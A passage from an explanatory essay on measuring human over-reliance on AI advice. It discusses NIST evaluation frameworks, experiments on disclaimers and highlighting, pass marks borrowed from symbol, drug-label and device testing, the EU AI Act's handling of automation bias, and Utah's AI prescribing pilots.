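Fixed prompts made the trip planner look safer than it was with people and the meal planner look much riskier. The meal planner's script may explain part of this. It had only eight prompts, and one made a request that most people planning dinner wouldn't, asking for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". With so few prompts and only three examples, the scores can't show how well model tests predict field tests in general, but they show that model tests can understate or overstate risk.

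The pilot also came close to measuring whether people notice mistakes. Participants said whether the application had revealed spoilers, for example, and annotators judged whether it had broken its rules. For the TV guide, the participants' answers gave a risk score of 0, while the annotators' gave 3.26. Participants may have missed spoilers, but someone who hasn't seen a series can't always recognise one. The annotators also counted it as a violation if the application withheld information it was allowed to share. A future test could match the two judgements for each conversation and ask participants and annotators the same question.

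That would need an agreed answer for each conversation, and ARIA was not designed to have one. NIST (2024) argued in its plan for the pilot that tests against a single "ground truth" can't assess the harms and impacts of language models. This is reasonable for a holiday itinerary, but a tester must decide which advice was wrong to calculate how often people accept wrong advice. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

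NIST AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues, covers monitoring after release. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and it identifies problems instead of setting measures. Its section on human factors finds too little research on how people and AI systems affect each other over time, and a poor understanding of who the users are, what they intend and how their behaviour changes. Logs don't reliably show what users intend, and workshop participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. If Ruth's chatbot asked "Was this helpful?", she might well say yes to the wrong reply, because she wouldn't yet know it was wrong.

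In August 2026 NIST released a draft of AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Marks (2026) explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. The draft favours several complementary methods, including tests in real use, and warns that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target.

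This flexibility lets a hospital design a test around Daniel's job. It also means an organisation that doesn't list over-reliance as a concern may never measure it, and two vendors could follow the framework and produce results that nobody can compare. NIST has also outlined a separate standard on AI testing, and doesn't expect that draft to prescribe particular methods either. Comments on AI 200-2 closed on 6 October.

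Two proposals from March 2026 are more specific about behaviour. One is FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, proposed by Schwartz and Waters, who had both worked on ARIA's design. Large panels of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, while scripted chatbot sessions covered the same tasks. FRAME would record whether people used the AI or ignored it, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations and whether they went back to their old way of working. Panellists would also describe what happened in their own words.

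Comparing the panels with the scripts would show where automated tests mislead, and if one organisation ran the panels, each hospital wouldn't have to pay to build its own. FRAME's count of overrides is limited as a measure of reliance because, like a rate of agreement, it doesn't show whether Daniel corrected mistakes or introduced them. So the tasks would need known right answers for at least some cases.

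*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) starts from those answers. Its measures come from records of people's decisions, not from questionnaires, and fall into four groups: the quality of the final decision, how people used the advice, what harm resulted, and what people learned over time. Two of the measures are close to the rates from Daniel's earlier test. "Accept-on-wrong" counts how often someone agrees with wrong advice, and "changed-to-wrong" counts how often someone abandons a right answer after seeing wrong advice. The "reliance slope" measures how strongly acceptance depends on whether the advice is right. In his test, Daniel ended up with the program's answer in 95% of the cases where it was right and 80% of those where it was wrong, so whether the program was right made only a small difference to his final answer.

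Lee's list also includes near misses, whether people can identify the system's failures, and whether what they learn carries over to a new version of the model. These would be useful to a hospital that has just installed an update. But the paper doesn't report a trial of the whole set or specify when a user counts as ready. Some of the measures also require the user to answer before seeing the advice, which isn't how Daniel normally works.

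A test could combine Lee's measures with FRAME's panels. If the panels' tasks included a few planted errors, and some panellists answered before seeing the system's advice, the same records would show how people used the system and how often it misled them. HAISTE, the proposed standard for testing people and AI together, could specify how to plant the errors and how many people to test, so that a hospital comparing two triage programs would at least have results from the same kind of test.

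## What a standard could require, and of whom

Agreeing on how to run a test doesn't settle what a provider has to do. For Daniel's program, a standard could require a design feature, such as a warning beside each ranking; a test, such as counting how many wrong rankings a group of nurses accepts; or a result, such as nurses correcting at least 70% of the wrong rankings. Features are the easiest to check, because an auditor only has to look at the screen, but many don't work reliably.

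### Whether warnings, highlights and explanations work

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three changes to AI advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice wrong about half the time. One group saw plain advice. The others saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, the same advice with the less certain words highlighted in red, or advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

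The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% |

People rejected more wrong advice with each of the three features, though the difference was borderline for the disclaimer. They also seemed to reject more right advice with highlighting and with the unstated answer, but those differences could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

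This is a surprisingly good result for one sentence of boilerplate, but a standard shouldn't be based on it. The disclaimer didn't improve the ratio on the bean jars, and with so many comparisons in one experiment, one of them could easily look significant by chance. Each participant also saw only four pieces of advice, while Daniel would see the disclaimer dozens of times in a shift. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

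Leaving the answer unstated backfired on the jars, where participants had to finish a calculation to find out what the AI suggested. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the share of bad advice that people rejected rose from 15% to 43%, but the share of good advice they followed fell from 91% to 67%. Some participants probably didn't think the calculation was worth doing. Users' own impressions would not have revealed such problems. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

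Explanations have a worse record. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested them in a think-aloud study and a large controlled experiment. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explanations alone made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. People followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and source citations were also associated with less over-reliance. No standard can require models to contradict themselves, and a provider that made its explanations more consistent would remove a clue that helped readers. The researchers suggest detecting inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them, which would help only as long as explanations for wrong answers still contain inconsistencies.

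Explanations designed to help people check an answer can work better than ones that defend it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a study in which people found 50% more mistakes in AI summaries when the AI criticised its own work. In another study, background information from outside the model reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. But it also made people more confident in their own judgements, even when the information was wrong.

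The effect of highlighting depends on the task and on what the provider highlights. Passi and colleagues report that when people researched cars with a language model, highlighting its less probable words more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the model had made a mistake. The same kind of highlighting gave programmers no measurable benefit. They worked faster and wrote better code when the tool instead marked the parts they would probably need to edit. Providers could follow a clause requiring them to "highlight uncertain output" with either design. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduce over-reliance but don't eliminate it.

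Stating the system's accuracy is the oldest of these ideas, and EU law will require it in the instructions for high-risk systems. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk on lessons from research, Liao reports that an accuracy figure changes how much people rely on a system overall, but the effect fades once they see how the system performs. Neither the figure nor an explanation of what it means helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Daniel may know that the program is right 95% of the time and still not know whether it is right about Ruth.

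Designers can also make people think before they see the answer, for instance by asking Daniel for his own ranking first. Bo and colleagues' experiment can't show how well this works, because every participant, including those who saw plain advice, answered first. The re-arrest study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed gave mixed results. The step also takes time, and with 20 people waiting, Daniel might enter a hasty guess just to see the program's ranking.

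### What a list of features can and can't do

A committee can still safely require features that give people control. An override button, for example, lets Daniel change a ranking whatever he thinks of the program, and without one he can't correct anything. The committee should be much more careful about features meant to change people's judgement, such as warnings, because the same feature can help on one task and do harm on another. A warning works only if Daniel notices it and thinks again about the right patients.

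A required feature is also hard to remove if it backfires, because a provider that removed it would no longer comply. Bans carry less of this risk. For example, a committee could forbid citations that don't support the claims they accompany. People can be reassured by references that nobody has checked, and a tester can look up each reference without recruiting any users.

A standard could instead require each provider to test whatever features it chooses. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* shows how this might work inside a company. Product teams identify how the AI can go wrong, who will use it and how serious a missed mistake would be. They then choose remedies and study whether users understand the product's limits, notice mistakes and can check its output. Microsoft warns that many remedies can backfire and calls evidence from user research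 "indispensable", but its framework doesn't set a pass mark.

### How other fields test what people understand

Other industries have tested ordinary users for decades, and they don't agree on whether a standard should set a number.

| Field | What testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety symbols, US standard ANSI Z535.3 | Ask people what a symbol means | At least 85% right and at most 5% dangerously wrong |
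| Public symbols, ISO 9186 | Ask people what a symbol means | None in the test method itself |
| Labels of non-prescription drugs, US | Ask people to apply the label to described situations | None fixed; the company sets a target for each message beforehand |
| Medical devices, IEC 62366 and US guidance | Watch people carry out tasks that could cause harm | No percentage; testers must analyse errors and remaining risks |

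The symbol standards come closest to a test of interpretation. ANSI Z535.3 sets one limit for people who don't understand a symbol and another for people who misread it in a dangerous way, which it calls a critical confusion. Someone who doesn't recognise a "no entry" symbol may ask what it means, but someone who thinks it means "exit here" may walk into the hazard. ISO 9186 describes how to run a comprehension test and lets whoever uses the results decide whether to accept the symbol. The 67% ISO pass mark that researchers often quote comes from an older standard on safety signs.

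The ANSI rule would suit the sentence telling Ruth to have her leg examined today. At least 85% of readers would have to say that she should see a doctor today, and no more than 5% could conclude that there was no hurry. A committee chose these percentages for symbols, so applying them to sentences would need its own justification, but setting both a minimum for correct readings and a maximum for this misreading would still work well.

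Companies that want to sell a drug without a prescription in the United States often have to show in a study that people understand its label. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks them to set a target for each important message before the study, based on the medical consequences of misunderstanding it. A target of 90% of participants is common for the most serious warnings. Companies often have to meet the target at the lower end of the margin of error, so with 400 participants, about 93% would have to answer correctly. The studies also include people with limited reading skills, whom an online test of chatbot users could easily miss.

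In addition to a study of whether people understand a drug's label, the FDA may want a self-selection study, in which people decide whether the drug is right for them, and an actual-use trial, in which they use it at home. Someone can explain a warning about blood pressure correctly and still buy the drug despite having high blood pressure. The three kinds of study roughly match interpretation, reliance and response, and a committee working on chatbots could use the same sequence.

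For medical devices, testers watch representative users work with the finished product in realistic conditions, and concentrate on tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Neither its guidance nor IEC 62366, the international standard on usability of medical devices, sets an acceptable error rate. If one nurse sets an infusion pump to ten times the right dose during a test, the manufacturer has to find out why and consider whether a different design would prevent the error, even if the other 14 nurses set the pump correctly.

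This approach is good at finding faults that a provider can fix, but a test with 15 people can't measure how common a fault is. A mistake that one user in ten makes will appear at least once in about 79% of such tests. A mistake that one user in 20 makes will appear in only about 54%.

### Where the comparison with symbols and labels breaks down

Testers can study the exact "no entry" symbol or drug label that people will see, because it is the same on every door or box. Ruth's chatbot, however, may write a reply that nobody has read before. A test of 200 of its replies shows how people understood those 200, and the provider has to assume that the rest are similar. The tester must therefore sample replies as well as people. If 2,000 people all read the same ten replies, the result will be precise for those ten but may not show much about how people understand the chatbot's other replies.

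A provider could avoid part of this problem by using fixed wording for the most important sentences. Whenever the chatbot classified a case as needing same-day care, it could begin with a tested sentence such as "See a doctor today, even if you feel well", and generate the rest freely. The ANSI approach would then apply to that sentence. The free text would still need testing, because a reassuring paragraph after the instruction could lead the user to ignore it.

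A deeper difference is that symbols and drug labels are supposed to be true, so people should understand and follow them, whereas a chatbot's reply may be wrong. Comprehension tests can therefore provide pass marks for interpreting replies but not for relying on them. Device tests come closer because they can include a fault or an alarm, but a manufacturer can usually list the ways its device fails, while nobody can list every wrong thing a chatbot might tell a user.

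### Three ways to set a pass mark for decisions

A standard on reliance could require people using the AI to be right at least a fixed share of the time. It could require them to do no worse than similar people without the AI, or no worse than the AI alone. The table applies these rules to three sets of results, with 75% as the fixed share.

| Test | At least 75% right | No worse than people without AI | No worse than the AI alone |
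|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's 100 cases: 70% alone, 80% for the program, 80% together | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bo and colleagues' logic questions: 36% alone, 50% for the advice, 46% together | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Naming a condition, Bean and colleagues: below the control group, 94.9% for the models, under 34.5% together | Fail | Fail | Fail |

**A fixed rate** is easy to explain and needs no comparison group, but whether a system meets it depends heavily on how hard the cases are. The logic questions were so hard that choosing the better of each person's first answer and the advice would have given only 62%, so no design could have reached 75%. A hospital with unusually sick patients could fail for the same reason. A provider could also pass by testing mostly easy cases, such as sprained ankles.

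**Comparison with people who don't have the AI** adjusts for difficulty, because both groups face the same cases. It also shows what matters most to Ruth, whether she would have been better off without the chatbot. But this test becomes too easy to pass as AI improves. If a program is right 95% of the time and nurses alone are right 70% of the time, a screen would pass if nurses using it with the program were right 71% of the time, although it wastes nearly everything the program could add.

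A committee would also need to define "no worse", since a small test can easily miss a real loss of accuracy. If accuracy is around 70%, a test would need roughly 1,300 people per group, each judging one case, to have a good chance of ruling out a loss of more than five percentage points.

**Comparison with the AI alone** exposes that waste. Passi and colleagues propose a stricter version as a practical yardstick, in which people and AI together must do better than either does alone. Few products would meet it, because combinations of people and AI have on average done worse than the better of the two. The milder version is flawed because Elif, the nurse who always copies the program, passes it simply by matching the program's results. It also makes little sense for Ruth, because the AI's own score is based on a complete description of the case, which someone like Ruth has to supply in a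 real conversation.

The comparison with people who don't have the AI is the best minimum of the three, if the tester also publishes the AI's own score. If nurses do better with the program than without it but worse than the program alone, the hospital should ask what their review adds. The hospital might give the nurses better information, or have them review only patients about whom the program has too little information. None of the three minimums accounts for how serious each mistake is, so the tester should also report missed emergencies separately.

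Liao raises a harder problem for chatbots that write, which is that people may disagree about what makes the text good. A job applicant may think a language model's cover letter is good if it is persuasive, while the employer wants it to be true and the other applicants want the competition to be fair. A committee can't set a pass mark for relying on such a letter until it decides whose criteria to use.

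### A sample clause, and how to meet it without helping anyone

The following clause is an illustration, not taken from any existing standard. It uses the test size that keeps errors as rare as they are in practice, at one wrong ranking in 50.

> Before release, the provider shall test the system with at least 385 emergency nurses. Each nurse shall judge the notes of 50 patients, one of whom has a wrong ranking. At least 70% of the nurses shall correct the wrong ranking. The nurses together shall overturn no more than 3% of the right rankings. The provider shall publish both figures.

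The clause limits both over-reliance and under-reliance, but a product can pass even when nurses make its results less accurate. Suppose a product only just passes. Out of 1,000 patients, the program gets 20 wrong, and the nurses correct 14 of those. It gets the other 980 right, but the nurses overturn about 29. They add about twice as many mistakes as they remove, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 96.5%. This could still be worthwhile if the 14 had blood clots and the 29 were only seen sooner than necessary. If the nurses instead sent some of the 29 to the waiting room when they needed urgent care, patients would be worse off.

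A vendor that wanted a pass more than a better product would have several options:

- **Choose an obvious error.** Nearly every nurse would correct it.
- **Test in a quiet room.** The clause doesn't mention queues, interruptions or night shifts.
- **Add a pop-up for the test.** Asking "Are you sure?" before every decision may raise the score, and the clause doesn't require the version on sale to have the same pop-up.
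- **Keep trying.** If the true share of nurses who catch the error is 68%, the product has about a one in five chance of reaching 70% by luck. If the vendor can run the test five times and publish the best result, the chance is about two in three.
- **Update the program afterwards.** The certificate would describe a product that no longer exists.

A committee could close most of these gaps. An independent body could draw the errors from the program's real mistakes, leaving out those that no competent nurse could detect. The provider could register every test in advance, publish them all, use the version on sale, and retest after any update that changes the rankings or the screen. The standard could also require that the nurses' corrections do more good than harm, with an agreed weight for each kind of mistake.

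Each repair makes the clause longer and the test more expensive, which could drive out small vendors. No laboratory test will fully reproduce a busy Saturday night at a hospital, so someone has to keep checking there. The provider can't do this alone, because it doesn't decide how many nurses are on duty.

### Who controls the result

Ideally, the party that answers for a result should be the one that can change it.

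| | What it controls | What a standard could require of it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Wording, layout, default choices, updates | User tests before release and after relevant updates, with published results |
| Deployer | Staffing, workload, training, rules for overriding | Enough time per decision, practice with planted errors, regular checks of the logs |
| User | Their own attention, within limits | At work, to follow training and report problems; at home, nothing |

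The EU's AI Act matches this pattern only partly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although psychologists trace it to workload, fatigue, training and the working environment as well as to design. The deployer controls most of these causes. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should be read as including awareness of automation bias. A court might agree, but the text doesn't make that certain for a deployer such as a hospital.

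They also expect some providers to think their own duty is only to notify people. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a provider that never checks whether its measures work has not done enough. This is a strong argument for requiring a test, but it doesn't settle what the test has to show.

Enforcement would be difficult even on their reading. If Daniel accepts one wrong ranking, nobody can tell from that decision alone whether automation bias caused it. Repeating the situation as an experiment would usually cost too much for a court case, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect judges to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as how many seconds each decision took.

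The parties may even disagree about which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring program whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the program picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule. The employer may still judge the process fair, and under EU discrimination law a percentage alone doesn't settle whether it is lawful. Anyone designing a test that counts how often people catch unfair outputs would first have to choose which of these views to use.

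Some systems could avoid the duty. Providers may assess for themselves whether a system on the Act's list of uses is not high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may follow such a system anyway. The system would still be exempt from the rules meant to make human review work, because a human is expected to review its output.

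Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. They think testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost, and suggest an expert-approved checklist as an alternative. The European draft has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", which suggests that the standards bodies are more willing than Laux and Ruschemeier feared. Bo and colleagues' results make the checklist look weaker, because a provider could truthfully tick "disclaimer", "highlighting" and "explanation" without knowing whether any of them helps its own users.

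Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that because the Act mentions only over-reliance, providers have a reason to design systems that people overrule too often. The deployer and the people affected would then suffer the consequences. A clause therefore needs a limit on how often people wrongly overturn outputs, even though the Act doesn't require one.

### Whether human oversight is the right thing to require

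Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that a better-designed duty of oversight would be enough. He argues that people can't reliably do what oversight policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors, and that requiring oversight that doesn't prevent harm gives agencies a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid blame for its failures by pointing to the person who signs off each decision. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would let the public review both before adoption.

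People's performance can improve. Pay and immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong advice, but they still accepted most of it, and few workplaces provide such incentives and feedback. These results are a reason to design oversight more carefully, but they do little to support relying on it as the main safeguard.

A second reply is that removing the human doesn't repair the algorithm. If the program misses blood clots and Daniel catches a third of them, patients are better off with him than without him, unless he introduces more errors than he catches. Green can accept this. He objects to what the hospital concludes from Daniel's presence, particularly if it buys a worse program because a nurse will be checking.

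A requirement to test oversight would meet part of Green's demand, since the hospital would have to know that Daniel catches only a third of the errors. It would not meet the rest, because no comprehension score or error rate can show whether a government should use an algorithm to decide who gets housing benefit. A certificate might make the problem worse if officials treated "tested for automation bias" as an answer to that question.

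In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin shows how blame can fall on the person with the least control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching a television show, with negligent homicide. Critics call someone in this position a "liability sponge". The driver was careless, but lapses like hers are predictable when people passively monitor a mostly reliable system.

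For civil cases, Htin starts from the US courts' negligence formula, under which a party should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose redesigning a screen would cost a provider $50,000, and keeping the old one creates a 2% chance of a missed clot that does $3 million of harm. The expected loss is $60,000, so the provider should pay for the redesign. Htin would make developers responsible for building a system that people can oversee, and deployers responsible for giving overseers a workable role and training them for failures. Both would monitor the system after release.

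This division is sensible, but the evidence raises problems with two details. Htin would treat it as a breach of duty to deploy an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without uncertainty displays and maps of what the model focused on, although these features often fail to help and sometimes mislead. Htin would also let developers defend themselves by showing that they followed a recognised framework, as a Texas law already does. If the framework only requires a process, a developer could document every step, know that most nurses miss the errors, and still have a defence in court. The defence would deserve more weight if the standard required a particular result, or at least required results to be published.

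### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which doctors check an AI's work closely at first and less closely as it proves reliable. The state can temporarily suspend some licensing rules so that a company can test a service. In January 2026 it began a year-long pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs, and doctors review renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. They then check random samples.

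A second pilot, with Nolla Health, began in October and lets an AI issue new prescriptions for acne. Its pass marks are public, as ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports.

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
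| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

For Nolla's pilot to move to the next stage, the AI must meet targets that include 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The pilot is one of the few arrangements with a required result, and that result determines how much human review remains.

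Agreement is a poor measure for that decision if the doctors see the AI's prescription before forming their own view. Suppose the AI is wrong for 10% of patients. If the doctors caught every error, they would agree with the AI 90% of the time and it would fail, but if they missed half of the errors, they would agree 95% of the time and it would pass. Careless review would therefore make the AI look ready for less review. The company could avoid this by having one of the two doctors write a prescription before seeing the AI's, at least for a sample of the first 100 patients.

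The other target is also weaker than it sounds. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, so an AI that often chose the wrong cream could meet the target. In the third stage, if the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. This may be acceptable for acne, but for blood pressure drugs, which Doctronic's AI can renew, a committee should want a larger sample or one aimed at riskier patients.

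In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and invited the board to review how often the AI and the doctors agreed. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. The company had analysed cases where doctors disagreed with the AI and rated none of the risks above "minor-to-moderate", but that analysis can't include cases where a doctor wrongly agreed.

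Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that companies in such schemes define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study performance later. He prefers a national system that licenses medical AI somewhat as states license doctors, with common tests of competence and continuing supervision. The state can reply that medical professionals reviewed the renewal plan and that it includes many of their suggestions. A staged pilot also produces evidence that a national body would need to set a good pass mark. But Bressman is right that results from two companies with different benchmarks will be hard to compare.

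The pilot is clearer than the AI Act about who is responsible for harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Patients keep their right to seek legal remedies from the company, which must also protect the state agencies involved from claims. A doctor who checks a sample of renewals months later is therefore a less obvious target for blame than Daniel would be.

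The part concerning patients is less developed. Before a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data and how to complain. Patients must acknowledge receiving this notice, but that doesn't show they understood it. As doctors do less review, the pilots depend more on patients to notice and report side effects. Before each reduction in review, the company could ask a sample of patients which symptoms mean they should stop treatment and whom to contact. A pass mark like the one for safety symbols would suit this test well.
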